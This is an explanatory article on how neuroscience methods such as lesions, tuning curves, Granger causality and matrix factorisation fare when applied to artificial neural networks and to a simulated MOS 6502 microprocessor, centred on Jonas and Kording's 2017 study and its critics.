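# Neuroscience analysis methods applied to artificial neural networks and microprocessors

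## What are these methods, and what kinds of system are they applied to?

Neuroscientists have standard methods for studying how a nervous system works. They damage a part and see which abilities disappear, record what makes a single cell respond, compare patterns of activity across many cells, and map the connections between cells. Researchers have also applied these methods to artificial neural networks, the type of program behind image recognition and chatbots, and to microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a microprocessor as if it were an animal's brain.

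Some researchers borrow these methods to understand the machine. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out that computer scientists have built systems they do not understand, and that cognitive scientists have faced a similar problem for about 70 years in trying to explain the human mind. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts and their interactions, and several of its techniques have close counterparts in neuroscience.

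Other researchers apply the methods to machines to test the methods themselves. They can't check a method's results about a brain because nobody has independent knowledge of how a brain works. With a machine, they can compare the results with ground truth, meaning independent and certain knowledge of how the system works.

### Neurons, artificial units and transistors

A unit here is the smallest working part under study. In a brain, it is the neuron, a cell that receives signals from other neurons across contacts called synapses. When the combined input is strong enough, the neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike. Researchers usually describe a neuron's activity by its firing rate, the number of spikes per second. This is a simplification. Jonas and Kording note that chemical signals also spread outside the synapses, and that the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs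 may do part of the computing. The human brain also has hundreds of types of neuron.

An artificial unit is a small piece of arithmetic loosely based on the neuron. It receives numbers x₁ to xₙ from other units, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection, positive or negative), adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

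Here b is a constant, the bias, and a is the unit's activation. A common choice of f turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. With weights of 0.5 and −1 and no bias, the inputs 3 and 1 then give an activation of 0.5, while the inputs 1 and 3 give zero. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, compares the weighted sum to the voltage inside a neuron before it fires, and the activation to the firing rate. The likeness is rough because, for instance, a single artificial unit can excite some of its neighbours and inhibit others, while neuroscientists generally assume that a real neuron does only one or the other.

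Engineers arrange the units in layers, groups of units that work side by side and usually take their inputs from the layer before. In a recurrent network some connections also run within a layer or back to an earlier one. The engineers choose this layout, but they do not choose the weights. Those come from training, typically by gradient descent. The procedure starts from random weights, runs the network on examples, measures its error L, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

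w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The term ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η sets the size of the step. After many repetitions the network can do the task, though no one has decided what any unit should contribute.

A transistor is an electrical switch with three terminals. The voltage on one terminal, the gate, determines whether current can flow between the other two. Two transistors in a row let current through only when both are on, and designers build logic gates from arrangements like this. They combine logic gates into circuits that add binary digits, and combine those circuits into the arithmetic section of a processor. The chip that Jonas and Kording studied has only one type of transistor. A typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than any transistor.

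The table compares brains, chips and artificial networks on points that affect how well a method works. The entries on brains and chips draw mainly on Jonas and Kording, and those on artificial networks draw mainly on Lindsay.

| | Brain | Artificial neural network | Microprocessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Evolution, then learning | Training, typically by gradient descent from random weights | Design by a small team of engineers |
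| Noise | Several sources of randomness in each neuron | None in most networks | None |
| Redundancy | High in large brains, lower in some small nervous systems | Varies; many units share the work in parallel | Little by design |
| Access | Partial, for both recording and intervention | Complete for anyone who holds the weights | Complete in a simulation |

Because neural responses are noisy, an experimenter recording from a neuron has to repeat a stimulus many times and average the responses, whereas a single run is enough for most artificial networks. Redundancy can hide the effect of removing a part, since other parts may perform the missing part's function, and a living brain can also reorganise itself after damage. Some small nervous systems are exceptions. Jonas and Kording mention the worm *C. elegans*, in which the loss of a single neuron can visibly change behaviour.

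Access to a system's internals affects how researchers argue as well as what they can measure. A neuroscientist with a puzzling result can always suspect the influence of a brain region that nobody recorded. Lindsay observes that researchers studying an artificial network cannot make this argument, because they have every activation and every connection, yet they may still lack an explanation. Ku and colleagues note, however, that the companies behind many leading language models keep the weights private, so outside researchers can study only the models' behaviour.

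The three systems also differ in how much of the correct explanation is already known. Engineers can explain a classic microprocessor from the single transistor up to the program it runs. No comparable account exists for a brain. An artificial network falls in between, because its developers know each weight, the architecture and the training objective, but not the steps by which the trained network reaches its answers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) says that researchers understand the substrate of language models very well but find it hard to say what individual parameters are for.

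### Four ways of looking inside

A lesion study tests which parts of a system are needed for which abilities. The experimenter disables a part, or examines a patient in whom an injury has damaged it, and checks what the system can no longer do. In artificial networks, this method is usually called ablation.

A tuning curve plots a unit's average response against some property of the input or output, such as the angle of a line or the brightness of a pixel. Researchers use it to identify what the unit responds to. A related measure, selectivity, is how much more strongly the unit responds to one category than to the others.

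Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares whole populations of units, even in systems as different as a monkey's brain and a computer program. The researcher presents the same stimuli to both systems and, for each system, makes a table of how different its responses to each pair of stimuli are (a dissimilarity matrix). The researcher then measures how well the two tables agree. If a cat and a dog evoke similar responses in both systems, and a car evokes a very different response in both, the agreement will be high.

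Connectomics is the attempt to map which units connect to which, and the complete map is called a connectome. The equivalent for a chip is its netlist, which lists all the transistors and the wires that join them. A brain connectome usually doesn't show how each unit turns its inputs into an output, which chip engineers know from the start.

Lesioning is the only one of these methods that changes the system under study. Tuning curves and RSA show that certain responses accompany certain stimuli. Ku and colleagues stress that such a correlation alone cannot establish that the behaviour depends on those responses.

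### Lazebnik's radio

Jonas and Kording got the idea of trying biologists' methods on a machine from Yuri Lazebnik's essay *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Researchers in his field were publishing about 10,000 papers a year, but the process seemed to him to get harder to understand with each new batch of facts. He suspected a flaw in biologists' general approach to problems. To find it, he followed his school mathematics teacher's advice to test a method on a problem with a known answer.

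Lazebnik imagined how biologists would repair a broken transistor radio if all they knew was that the box ought to play music. The radio had about a hundred components, roughly as many as a fairly complex cell signalling pathway has molecules, and like such a pathway it converts one kind of signal into another.

In the story, the biologists first raise money for a large supply of identical working radios and sort the parts by colour and shape. Then they remove components one at a time, or shoot metal particles at the radios and study the ones that malfunction. One researcher happens to find a wire whose removal stops the music, and the extendable object at the end of it becomes known as the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory shows that some radios play without it and need a graphite object instead. The two sides argue until someone finds a switch that determines which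 object the radio needs. Readers who know radios will probably recognise the two objects as aerials and the switch as a waveband selector. The biologists get every lesion result right but never form the concept of an aerial.

Lazebnik asks whether all this work would help the biologists repair the radio. Sometimes it would. If a component is red in the working radios but black and smelling of burnt paint in the broken one, replacing it will probably fix the radio. But his radio also had adjustable components, and when several of these are out of tune, neither their appearance nor their connections reveal the fault. The biologists could catalogue every part, map all the wiring and keep a full record of lesions, and still fail where a trained repairman would succeed. Lazebnik attributes the difference to language. An engineer's circuit diagram follows fixed rules and includes quantities, such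 as the capacitance of each capacitor, from which one can calculate what the device should do.

Lazebnik's essay is a thought experiment and partly a joke, so it is not evidence that biologists would fail to fix a radio. Later writers took from it the standard that a person understands a device if they can fix it. This standard is loose, because someone can sometimes repair a radio without understanding it, by replacing a burnt component with one of the same colour. Jonas and Kording give a stricter version for the brain, in which understanding a region means describing its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them accurately enough that an artificial part could replace it. They used a microprocessor instead of a radio, because a radio is much simpler than a nervous system.

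### Marr's levels of analysis

The vision scientist David Marr proposed a different standard, that a complex information-processing system needs to be explained at several levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and what counts as a correct solution. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses to solve it, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

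One of Marr's examples was a cash register. At the computational level, the register does addition, and the rules of arithmetic explain why the cashier can enter the items in any order and get the same total. At the algorithmic level, it might add column by column from the right and carry, though counting up one penny at a time would give the same total. At the implementation level, it could use gears or transistors. Someone who studied only the gears could describe every tooth without noticing that the machine adds. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) argued that perception likewise cannot be explained by studying neurons alone, just as bird flight cannot be explained by studying feathers without aerodynamics.

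Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, traces the framework to his work with Werner Reichardt on the visual system of the fly, in which they distinguished circuits, algorithms and the behaviour of the whole animal. In discussions in the spring of 1976, Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. The paper that followed, Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four levels, including an extra one for the mechanisms between algorithm and hardware, but the three-level version became standard.

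The computational level is the easy place to start with artificial networks, because people specified the training goal. A language model's main training task is to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. According to Ku and colleagues, McCoy and co-workers reasoned from this that such models should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that should not matter. McCoy's team asked GPT-4, a 2023 model, to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, which presumably appears less often in writing. The researchers could predict this pattern without access to the model's units, but the result does not show what steps GPT-4 takes when it counts.

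Poggio now thinks the original list of levels is too short. Engineers can train a machine to recognise objects without knowing which algorithm it ends up using, so he adds learning and evolution as levels above computation. In remarks that Poggio prints, his colleague Joel Leibo doubts that anyone could give a complete description of a system at the level of learning. Another colleague, Keith Nishihara, would rather treat learning as one more problem with its own computation, algorithm and mechanism.

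Most neuroscientists seem to want an explanation close to the algorithmic level. Lindsay describes the usual goal as a simplified account of how a circuit transforms information. Lindsay's example is an influential account of vision in which successive brain areas are "untangling" the responses to different objects until they are easy to tell apart. Such an account explains much more than which areas take part in vision.

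A chip shows the same gap between finding where a function sits and explaining how the system performs it. If an experimenter disables transistors one by one and finds a patch without which sums come out wrong, they have located something addition depends on. But the patch might do the adding, deliver the numbers to the circuit that adds, or only supply that circuit with power. An explanation would give the rule for each column of the sum. In the rightmost column of a binary sum, for example, the circuit writes a 1 if exactly one of the two digits is 1, and carries a 1 to the next column if both are. Anyone who knows these rules can predict the result for numbers nobody has tried and build a different circuit that does the same job.

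Jonas and Kording regard localisation, at any scale, as only a first step towards understanding of this kind. They add that a researcher who already knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. Poggio and Reichardt made a similar argument about the fly in 1976, saying that what researchers learn at a higher level helps them choose the right experiments at a lower one.

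## What happened when brain-research methods were applied to a microprocessor?

When Jonas and Kording began their project, neuroscientists were preparing to record from far more cells than before. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, a web page about the project, Jonas mentions American research programmes that aimed to record from a million neurons at once. He saw a circular problem in this. Nobody could test whether the existing analysis methods would make sense of such data until the data existed, and without tested methods nobody could tell whether the data would be useful. A simulated microprocessor avoids the problem because it immediately provides complete data, along with the ground truth.

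Jonas and Kording disabled transistors, measured tuning curves, looked for coordinated firing, averaged activity over regions, estimated which regions influence which, and reduced the whole chip's activity to a few components. They also sorted some transistors into types by their wiring. They did not run RSA, so their study is not evidence for or against it.

### Recovering the netlist

The chip was the MOS 6502, which a small team of former Motorola engineers designed and released in 1975. It ran the Apple I, and close variants ran the Commodore 64 and the Atari 2600 games console. According to *"Digital archaeologists" excavate the microprocessor* in Archaeology magazine, the engineer Bill Mensch drew the entire layout by hand on one sheet of paper, which is now lost. Anyone who wanted the wiring therefore had to recover it from a physical chip, much as anatomists do from brain tissue.

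Greg James, a graphics software engineer, photographed the layers of the 6502 microprocessor for Visual 6502, a project with Barry and Brian Silverman. He bought two of the chips online for $10 each and dissolved the plastic casing with hot sulfuric acid. He photographed the top layer of metal wires, which mainly supply power, then removed the metal with a mixture of acids and photographed the thin silicon wires beneath it. Finally, he removed those wires and photographed the bare silicon base. He enlarged the photographs and lined them up on top of each other.

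The team then traced the outline of every conducting region. According to Visual 6502, they spent about two months trying to automate the tracing before deciding that clicking out the shapes by hand worked better. Tracing the 6502 by hand took them a month. The circuit can be worked out from the outlines because simple geometric rules determine what connects to what. For example, a thin silicon wire crossing a conducting strip of the base forms a transistor, with the wire as its gate. A program applied these rules to the outlines and produced the netlist. James, Silverman and Silverman (2010), in *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*, report only 8 errors among more than 20,000 components, all of which they corrected during tracing.

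The netlist has 3,510 transistors that act as switches. The team inferred another 1,018 from the circuit layout. These additional transistors each hold a wire at high voltage unless a switch connects it to ground, and Jonas and Kording did not count them among the chip's units. There is good evidence that the netlist is right. According to Archaeology, an enthusiast loaded it into a reprogrammable chip, connected that chip to an old Atari 2600 and ran games on it.

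### The simulator and its three behaviours

The simulator calculates the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, step by step, and generates about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. It also includes the Television Interface Adaptor, the separate Atari chip that draws the picture. Jonas and Kording used an optimised version that ran 1,000 clock cycles per second, roughly a thousandth of the real processor's speed.

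The researchers treated three video games as the chip's behaviours: Space Invaders (1978), Donkey Kong (1981) and Pitfall (1981). They simulated ten seconds of each, which gave more than 250 frames per game. They also tried Asteroids but dropped it because it did not reliably produce a picture.

The recordings show the games starting up and running without a player, because the simulation was too slow to play and no one had yet reconstructed the hardware that reads the joystick. Jonas and Kording accept that a video game is a complicated thing to call a behaviour. But they point out that even a simple laboratory task for an animal involves attention, several senses and movement, so a game may require fewer kinds of computation than that task.

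### What a correct explanation looks like

A processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory and carries it out. A circuit called the decoder turns the instruction into electrical signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. These parts include registers, which store eight binary digits each. Most arithmetic uses a register called the accumulator. The arithmetic logic unit does the calculations, and the processor can write the results to a register or to memory. Status bits record facts about recent results, such as whether the last one was zero.

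An instruction might, for example, tell the processor to add a number to the accumulator. The arithmetic unit does this with a chain of one-bit adders, one for each column of the sum. Each adder takes two digits A and B and a carry C from the column to its right, and produces

sum = A ⊕ B ⊕ C

carry out = 1 if at least two of A, B and C are 1, otherwise 0

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values it joins is 1. Among the logic gates in an adder is the NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Two switching transistors in a row connect its output wire to ground, and when both are on, they pull the wire down to 0.

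An explanation of this kind covers a processor from its instructions down to its transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether the results would guide a researcher towards such an explanation. They did not expect any single method to produce all of it. The explanation does not mention video games, which matters for their first experiment.

### Disabling one transistor at a time

For each transistor in turn, Jonas and Kording forced the input high, so that the transistor stayed on permanently, and started each game. If the system did not draw the first frame, they counted the game as lost.

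| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two of the three | 200 |
| One of the three | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

The transistor counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has, but the error doesn't affect the argument. More than half of the transistors were necessary for at least one game, and 186 appeared specialised, because disabling any one of them stopped a single game and left the other two running. In a brain, damage that removes one ability and spares similar ones is usually taken as a sign of specialisation. By that reasoning, some of the chip's transistors are specialised for Donkey Kong and others for Space Invaders.

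The 6502 processor has no transistors dedicated to particular games. It went on sale three years before Space Invaders, the earliest of the games tested, so its designers cannot have included a part for any of them. Each game's program is stored in a memory chip outside the processor, and the same processor carries out whatever instructions it receives. Jonas and Kording call the finding that some transistors seemed specific to one game "grossly misleading", because the transistors only help to perform simple operations such as addition.

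Disabling a transistor can stop a single game even if the transistor is not specialised for that game. Suppose that one transistor helps to pass the carry from the fourth column of a sum to the fifth. Disabling it leaves it stuck on, so the carry always has the same value and every sum that needs the other value comes out wrong. If Donkey Kong does such a sum before its first frame and the other two games do not, only Donkey Kong will stop. This result would be correct and repeatable, but it would be a mistake to assume that the behaviours tested match the functions of the parts. The experiment compared three games, so it could only reveal specialisation for a game.

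The two descriptions of the transistor also lead to different predictions about a fourth game. A researcher who believed in a Donkey Kong transistor would expect the game to run without it, while one who knew about the carry would expect the game to fail if it depended on that kind of sum. Jonas and Kording think their lesion results are unlikely to hold for other games.

The other groups of transistors are no easier to interpret. The 1,560 that every game needed could belong to the clock, the decoder or anything else that a program uses in its first moments, and the lesion result is the same for all of them. The 1,565 that no game needed probably have a function too, because engineers put little redundancy into a chip like this. Some may serve instructions that none of the games had used by the first frame. Others may already have been on whenever their state mattered, in which case the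 lesion changed nothing, because Jonas and Kording forced transistors on instead of removing them. A transistor that is stuck on can also hold a wire at the wrong voltage and disturb working circuits, so some failures may reflect this interference more than the loss of a part.

Larger lesions would give clearer results. For example, removing the whole graphics chip would show that the picture depends on it. Jonas and Kording agree but do not consider this understanding, for the same reason they give about localisation in general. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), Jonas called the gap between knowing that a broken transistor stops a game and knowing how that transistor helps the chip compute "incredibly vast".

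### Transistors tuned to brightness

Recording from single neurons is the oldest way to find out what they respond to, and it relies on detecting spikes. Transistors do not produce spikes, so Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike. The resulting spike trains looked surprisingly like those of neurons.

They then tested whether transistors were tuned to the brightness of the picture. At each moment, they noted the luminance of the pixel the system had just displayed and counted a transistor's spikes over the previous 100 time steps. The tuning curve showed the average count for each luminance value. They used Space Invaders because its luminance values were the most evenly represented of the three games. Each game has only a few colours, so the curves have few points.

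A small number of transistors were strongly tuned to the pixel's brightness. Some had a simple curve with one peak, meaning they switched most often at a particular brightness, and others had more complicated curves. Neuroscientists have built much of their picture of the visual system from curves like these. But Jonas and Kording knew what the five transistors they illustrated do, and none is directly related to the pixel's brightness.

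Jonas and Kording suspect that the transistors' tuning curves for brightness reflect differences between stages of the game. If the program runs one piece of code while the screen is mostly dark and another while it is mostly bright, every transistor that is busier during the second piece will seem tuned to bright pixels, whatever its job is. The correlation is real, and someone could even use these transistors to guess the brightness of the screen, but it arises because switching and brightness both depend on which part of the program is running.

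Tuning curves are similarly ambiguous in the brain. Jonas and Kording note that a neuron may be tuned to a quantity because it calculates that quantity, supplies something the calculation needs, or receives the result. The tuning curve looks the same in each case. They allow that tuning curves may suit brains better than microprocessors, since brain areas seem more modular, but add that close studies of single areas have found a great variety of responses.

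### Weak correlations between pairs, strong correlations overall

Neuroscientists also study how cells fire together. In one method, the experimenter divides time into short bins and records a "spike word" for each bin, with a 1 for every unit that fired and a 0 for every unit that did not. With 64 units, each word has 64 digits. In 2006, Elad Schneidman and co-workers used this method on nerve cells and found that weak correlations between pairs can coexist with strongly coordinated activity in the population.

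Jonas and Kording picked 64 transistors at random from those with near-average activity and recorded their spike words over the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders. Most pairs were hardly correlated, but the transistors did not switch independently of each other. When Jonas and Kording shuffled the data to break up any coordination and counted the spikes in each word again, the frequency of words with few or many spikes changed greatly. Shuffling would have made no difference if the transistors had been independent.

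The two results are compatible because small correlations add up across many pairs. If N units each have variance v, and every pair has the correlation ρ, the variance of the total number of spikes is

variance of total = N · v · (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If every pair among 64 units has a correlation of only 0.05, the variance of their total is 4.15 times what it would be if the units were independent. A researcher who looked at any single pair would see almost no relationship. The value 0.05 is an illustration, not a measurement from the chip.

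Researchers often hope to learn something about how neurons interact from a pattern of weak correlations between pairs of neurons and strong correlations across a population. The microprocessor's transistors produced similar statistics, even though they interact in a very simple way, by changing the voltage on a wire that leads to other transistors. Very different kinds of interaction can therefore produce this pattern, so researchers can't identify the kind of interaction from the pattern alone.

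### Rhythms in different regions of the chip

Many brain recordings do not distinguish single cells. An electrode in brain tissue picks up the combined electrical activity of the cells around it, called the local field potential, and a brain scanner averages over much larger volumes. Jonas and Kording imitated this by adding up the switching of all the transistors around a chosen point, then smoothing the signal slightly over time. Transistors further away counted for less, according to a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of half a millimetre, on a chip measuring about 4 by 3.5 millimetres.

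During Donkey Kong the averages looked quite like real brain signals. Different regions had different rhythms, and the power P of the signal fell with frequency f roughly as a power law:

P(f) ∝ 1/f^α

for some constant α. Neuroscientists have found similar relations in the brain. Some take them as evidence of self-organised criticality, the idea that a system settles by itself at the border between activity that dies out and activity that spreads without limit. Others have suggested that rhythms show what a region is computing, or how regions communicate with each other.

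Jonas and Kording had expected the processor's activity to be concentrated at a few frequencies because it runs on a regular clock. Instead, it contained a mixture of frequencies similar to the brain's. Researchers often attribute the brain's mixture to its variety of cells and chemical signals, but the chip has only one type of transistor. The rhythms reflect loops in the programs, which make activity repeat. Their exact frequencies and locations are side effects of the computation, though, and the chip does not use them to transmit information. Jonas and Kording think it would make little sense to describe the processor as a set of coupled oscillators or to attribute criticality to it.

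The result on the chip shows that regional rhythms or a power law are weak evidence that brain rhythms have a function, because both can appear in a system where they have none. Brain rhythms may still have a function.

### Estimating which region influences which

Averaged signals also let researchers estimate how regions affect one another without disturbing any of them. A common tool is Granger causality, which the economist Clive Granger introduced in 1969. The idea is that if a signal X influences a signal Y, then the past of X should help to predict Y. The researcher fits two models. One predicts Y from its own last p values:

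Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + aₚY(t−p) + e(t)

The other also uses the last p values of X:

Y(t) = a′₁Y(t−1) + … + a′ₚY(t−p) + b₁X(t−1) + … + bₚX(t−p) + e′(t)

Here e and e′ are the prediction errors. A usual measure of the influence of X on Y is

G = ln( variance of e / variance of e′ )

If the past of X doesn't improve the prediction, both models have equally large errors and G is zero. If it halves the error variance, G is about 0.69. In the conditional version, both models also include the past of the other recorded signals, so G excludes information that those signals already supply.

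The method measures prediction, which is not the same as causation. If a hidden third signal reaches X first and Y a moment later, X will help predict Y without affecting it.

Jonas and Kording applied the conditional version to five regions of the chip: two parts of the decoder, the status bits, some of the registers and part of the accumulator. For each game, they cut the signals into 100 one-millisecond pieces and based the predictions on the last 20 values. The table compares the main results with the facts about the chip.

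| Result of the analysis | Fact about the chip |
|---|---|
| The registers influence the accumulator | Correct |
| The decoder influences the status bits | Correct |
| The decoder influences the registers | Fits the standard account, in which the decoder's signals control the registers |
| The two parts of the decoder influence each other (Donkey Kong) | Wrong: they work independently |
| The accumulator does not influence the registers (Pitfall) | Wrong: it does |

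The method falsely detected an influence between the two parts of the decoder. A plausible cause is that both parts receive the same instruction, which was not among the recorded signals. The method also missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A neuroscientist who got the same five results from a brain could not tell which were correct. Even a correct diagram of these influences would not show what the regions do to the data that pass between them.

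Five regions and a handful of links are too few to measure how often the method fails. Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, later ran a much larger test on the same simulator and games, looking at influences between single transistors rather than regions. They first established the true influences by changing the state of each transistor in turn at 320 points in the run and recording which others behaved differently during the next half clock cycle. They counted one transistor as a cause of another if changing the first made any difference to the second. They needed this experiment because the netlist shows which transistors are connected but not the direction in which effects travel.

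Real influences between transistors were rare. In one stretch of the run, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs were causal. Wang and Kording therefore used a score based on the share of a method's reported links that are real, averaged over stricter and looser settings. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing would score about 0.01 in that stretch. A simple form of Granger causality, which looks at two transistors at a time, averaged 0.12 to 0.13 across the three games. This is much better than guessing, but most of the links it reports are false. Plain correlation, which ignores the order of events, averaged between 0.10 and 0.13. The use of past values, the central idea of Granger's method, therefore brought almost no advantage on this chip.

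Wang and Kording got better results from the same data with a neural network. They trained it on pairs of transistors from one half of the chip, with the true influences as the correct answers, and tested it on pairs from the other half. It averaged between 0.44 and 0.49, including on Space Invaders and Pitfall, although all its training examples came from Donkey Kong. The recordings therefore contained a good deal of information about causes that the standard methods did not extract. To train a network like this for a brain, however, researchers would need a large number of known influences between neurons, which they would have to find by disturbing the neurons directly.

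The experiments also showed that a single transistor's effect depends on what the processor is doing at the time. Changing transistor 452, which acts on a wire of the chip's clock circuit, altered a large part of the chip at one moment in the run but very little at two earlier moments. Changing transistor 134 had no effect on any other transistor at the moment tested, though it is wired to the rest of the circuit. A lesion that lasts for the whole run, like those of Jonas and Kording, therefore combines a transistor's effects at many different moments.

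### Reducing the whole chip to six components

The last analysis used every transistor at once, as some laboratories now do with the neurons of very small animals. A recording of thousands of units is too large to read directly, so researchers usually look for a few underlying patterns that account for most of it. Jonas and Kording used non-negative matrix factorisation. They put the recording into a table X with one row for each of the 3,510 transistors and one column for each time step, and looked for two smaller tables, W and H, such that

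X ≈ WH

H contains a few patterns of activity over time, called components. W gives the amount of each component in each transistor. With six components, the activity of transistor i is

xᵢ(t) ≈ wᵢ₁h₁(t) + wᵢ₂h₂(t) + … + wᵢ₆h₆(t)

A computer searches for the values in W and H that minimize the total squared difference between X and WH. No value may be negative, so the components can add together but cannot cancel each other out.

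The researcher chooses the number of components. Jonas and Kording tried several numbers and kept six because it gave the most easily interpreted results. They then compared each component from Space Invaders with 25 signals whose purpose on the chip they knew, and found some close matches. One component followed the processor's clock. Another followed the second clock signal, which is high when the first is low. A third followed the line that switches between reading from memory and writing to it.

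These matches are correct, and the signals are important. The 6502 runs on a two-phase clock, and every program has to read and write memory. Neuroscientists usually take a match of this kind as a sign that the variable matters to the brain. But someone who knew only these three facts would not know that the chip has a decoder, registers or adders, and could not explain how it carries out an instruction. In the May 2016 preprint, Jonas and Kording added that even these findings probably did not require the full recording, because the clock and the read-write signal affect so much of the chip that a cruder recording could have revealed them.

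The researchers looked for matches between six components and 25 signals, which makes 150 comparisons. They chose the number of components because it gave clear results, then presented the clearest matches. This does no harm when the purpose of every signal is known in advance. A brain researcher doesn't have that knowledge and has to choose which variables to compare, often from those the experiment already controls. With the same freedom of choice, that researcher could easily find a match and attach too much importance to it.

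Jonas and Kording give several reasons why the method found so little. The games were similar and the recordings covered only their start, so the data left out much of what the processor can do. The method adds components in fixed proportions, while transistors work as switches whose effects depend on one another. It also puts all six components on one level, although the chip has parts within parts.

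### The authors' conclusion and their proposals

Jonas and Kording concluded that the standard methods had found real structure in the chip but had come nowhere near explaining it satisfactorily. They were struck by how similar the results were to published findings about brains. The results gave very little insight into the chip, although a researcher might take similar findings about a brain as a sign of progress. Because they had noiseless data on every transistor, and as much of it as they wanted, they doubt that larger recordings alone will explain the brain. They blame the current approaches, not the abilities of neuroscientists, who could certainly learn how a processor works.

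"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" warns against generalising too quickly from a processor to a brain, and other neuroscientists have questioned the comparison more strongly. The paper still finds little reason to assume that the methods work better on brains. Brains also have modules that change their inputs and outputs, oscillations that may act as clocks, and a few connections that matter more than most.

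The main proposal in "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" is to design experiments that isolate one computation. If the processor only repeated the same arithmetic operation, instead of running a game, a lesion that spoiled the result would point to the circuits for that operation. The study did not try this because neuroscientists know of no way to make an animal's brain perform a single kind of computation. The paper also suggests controlling all the inputs to one region and recording all its outputs, as physiologists do with a slice of brain tissue in a dish. A researcher who suspected that the region was an adder could then feed in pairs of binary numbers and check for their sum.

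That kind of experiment requires a theory. Jonas told Science News that the results should make researchers cautious about collecting large data sets without testable theories, although he does not think large data sets are useless. In the paper, Jonas and Kording admit that theorizing is also difficult because the number of possible models of the brain is enormous. If the brain is simple, people may guess the right model and confirm it, but if it is not, guessing and testing may never find it.

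*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* calls for analysis methods that look for levels of organisation and that combine data from several processors, just as a finding about one animal should hold for others of its kind. It suggests that neuroscientists develop such methods on processors first, where they can check the results. Researchers who study how to infer causes from data have begun to use the 6502 chip in this way. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data*, a 2024 survey, includes the 6502 simulator among the data sets suitable for testing methods of inferring causes.

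## Was the microprocessor a fair test of the methods?

Jonas and Kording drew conclusions about brain research from experiments on a chip. How similar the chip must be to a brain depends on the conclusion. The chip's power law shows that such a law does not prove self-organised criticality, even if the chip is very unlike a brain. But Jonas and Kording also see little reason to think that the methods work better on brains in general. The strength of that view depends on how similar brains and chips are, and most of the objections dispute that similarity.

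Steve Fleming, a cognitive neuroscientist, published a blog post called *False functional inference* within days of the 2016 preprint. In the extract reprinted in Improbable Research's *How well scientists understand how to figure out how the brain works* (2016), he calls the findings humbling for a neuroscientist, though perhaps not surprising to a chip designer. He judged that most of the analyses had given misleading or trivial results. Noigroup's *Ed Yong in The Atlantic* quotes him on the damaged transistors, which he too regarded as carrying out only simple functions. Fleming took the study as a reason to rethink what his field was trying to achieve. Other writers questioned whether the test was fair.

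### Layers that hide their workings

*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, argues that the chip is a misleading stand-in for a brain because engineers design each layer of a computer so that the layers above and below it depend only on a fixed interface. The engineer who designs a transistor hardly thinks about video games, and a programmer can often write software without knowing which chip will run it. So there is no reason to expect the activity of a single transistor to vary with anything on the screen.

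Brains have no such separation, according to the essayist. Development and learning can change an animal's behaviour only by gradually changing how its neurons connect and fire. They cannot redesign vision and leave the rest of the brain unchanged. The essayist thinks this gradual process ties neural activity much more closely to the animal's surroundings. The evidence includes "Jennifer Aniston neurons", cells that respond to one particular person, and experiments in which researchers erased specific memories in animals or predicted an animal's path from its brain activity.

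Training shapes an artificial network in a similar way, because gradient descent adjusts the weights according to how well the whole network performs. Researchers have found many interpretable units in language models and have changed the models' output in predictable ways by turning the activity of such units up or down.

Jonas and Kording had already replied to the general objection that brains are not processors by pointing to the brain's modules, its clock-like rhythms and its areas of mixed cells. None of these similarities fully answers the essayist's argument. A brain can have several modules without any separation between layers. Clock-like rhythms are a reason to be careful with analyses of rhythms, but not with tuning curves. Mixed cells make averages hard to interpret in an area such as V1, where the cortex first processes visual input, but a single cell there can still respond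 reliably to something in the world.

The chip results raise a different problem for the essayist, because the transistors tuned to brightness would also have looked easy to interpret to someone who did not know the chip. Finding more interpretable patterns in brains and networks than in chips therefore does not show that the interpretations are correct. Steering is better evidence, because the researcher predicts what will happen and can be wrong. The chip study included no equivalent test. Its lesion experiment recorded only whether the first frame appeared, so it cannot show whether manipulating a transistor tuned to brightness could have changed the brightness.

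The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from gradual training. The essayist thinks it is why single units are readable. Jonas and Kording saw it as a warning in 2017. They argued that researchers had made some progress in understanding networks that classify images, but more complex networks were still opaque, so a brain that learns by anything like gradient descent might be hard to understand too. Researchers have since found far more structure inside networks. But according to *Understanding Large Language Models*, current explanations typically cover only a narrow subset of a model's capabilities, prompts or neurons. The essayist doesn't claim much more. Researchers can find internal variables that track things in the world, and can sometimes use them to steer behaviour, but they cannot explain a brain or a language model as thoroughly as an engineer can explain a chip.

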